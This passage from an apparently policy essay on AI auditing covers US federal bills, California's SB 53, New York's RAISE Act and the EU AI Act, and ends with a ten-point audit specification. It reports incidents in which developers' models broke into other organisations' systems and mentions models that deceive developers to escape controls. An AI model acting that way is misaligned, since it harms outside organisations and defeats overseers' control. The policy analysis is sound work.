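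The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, avoids this problem by using government staff. It would also cover models that a developer uses only internally, such as the research model in one of Anthropic's incidents. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. But evaluators who spend years inside a company may grow friendly with its employees, so they would need to be rotated and checked, as private auditors do. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

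Anthropic has circulated a bill of its own. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government would have to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking a model. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Requiring a court's approval protects developers from political favouritism, which is a real concern, but auditors will often warn of serious weaknesses well before anybody can prove that a catastrophe is imminent.

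None of these bills is close to becoming law. The first version of the FRONTIER Act had sponsors from both parties when they introduced it on 23 July, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, but its Republican co-author has not formally joined the new version. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Later that month, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

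### State laws and the European Union

California's 2025 law SB 53 is the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced AI, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It doesn't require an external audit. But a developer that breaks its published policies can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so an auditor's finding could become evidence in a state case.

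SB 53 gives officials no emergency powers, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act require developers to report a model that deceives them to escape controls, but otherwise generally require reports only when there is actual harm, such as injury or loss of property. A model that broke into an outside system and did no damage might therefore go unreported.

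States can also go to court. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau and colleagues. If Florida won, the court could set the terms of outside oversight, much as the Justice Department's settlement did for the Nasdaq dealers.

The European Union has the clearest power to penalise developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

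On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. If they are right, the Commission could punish failures in a product but would have little power over the internal work where these incidents began.

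European law also requires developers to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* finds the scope of that duty unclear. This uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software. An auditor who could read a developer's list of unreported incidents would at least show regulators what the company had decided not to report.

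The way the law identifies the riskiest models leaves another gap. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Ansari explains that a developer can get better results from a smaller model by running it longer on each problem. A model trained with 10²⁴ calculations might then match one trained with 10²⁶ and still fall below the threshold. Audit rules based on what a model can do would be harder to avoid.

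### A specification for an AI audit

A first audit is unlikely to meet all of these conditions. The first, seventh and ninth matter most, because a developer that chooses the auditor, keeps the report to itself and faces no penalty can make the other conditions ineffective.

1. **Choice of auditor.** An agency assigns the auditor from an approved list. The developer can object only by showing a conflict of interest.
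2. **Payment.** The fee comes from a fund that no developer controls, covers the full cost of the work and doesn't depend on the findings.
3. **Independence.** The lead auditor owns no shares in the developer, didn't help design its controls and must wait before taking a job there.
4. **Standards.** Somebody outside the company has approved written standards before the audit begins.
5. **Access.** The auditor can examine internal models, search complete logs, interview staff privately and see incidents that the developer chose not to report. The report lists every refusal.
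6. **Back-checks.** A government institute repeats a secret sample of the tests on a saved copy of the same system.
7. **Reporting.** The agency and the developer receive the full report on the same day. The auditor publishes a summary that states the level of assurance and what the audit left out.
8. **Expiry.** The conclusion lapses after a year, or sooner if the developer makes a major change to the model, its tools or its safeguards.
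9. **Consequences.** A named official can fine the developer or delay a release, has to respond to serious findings by a fixed date and publishes the reasons.
10. **Protection.** The developer can't sue an auditor for an honest report or cut off access in retaliation.
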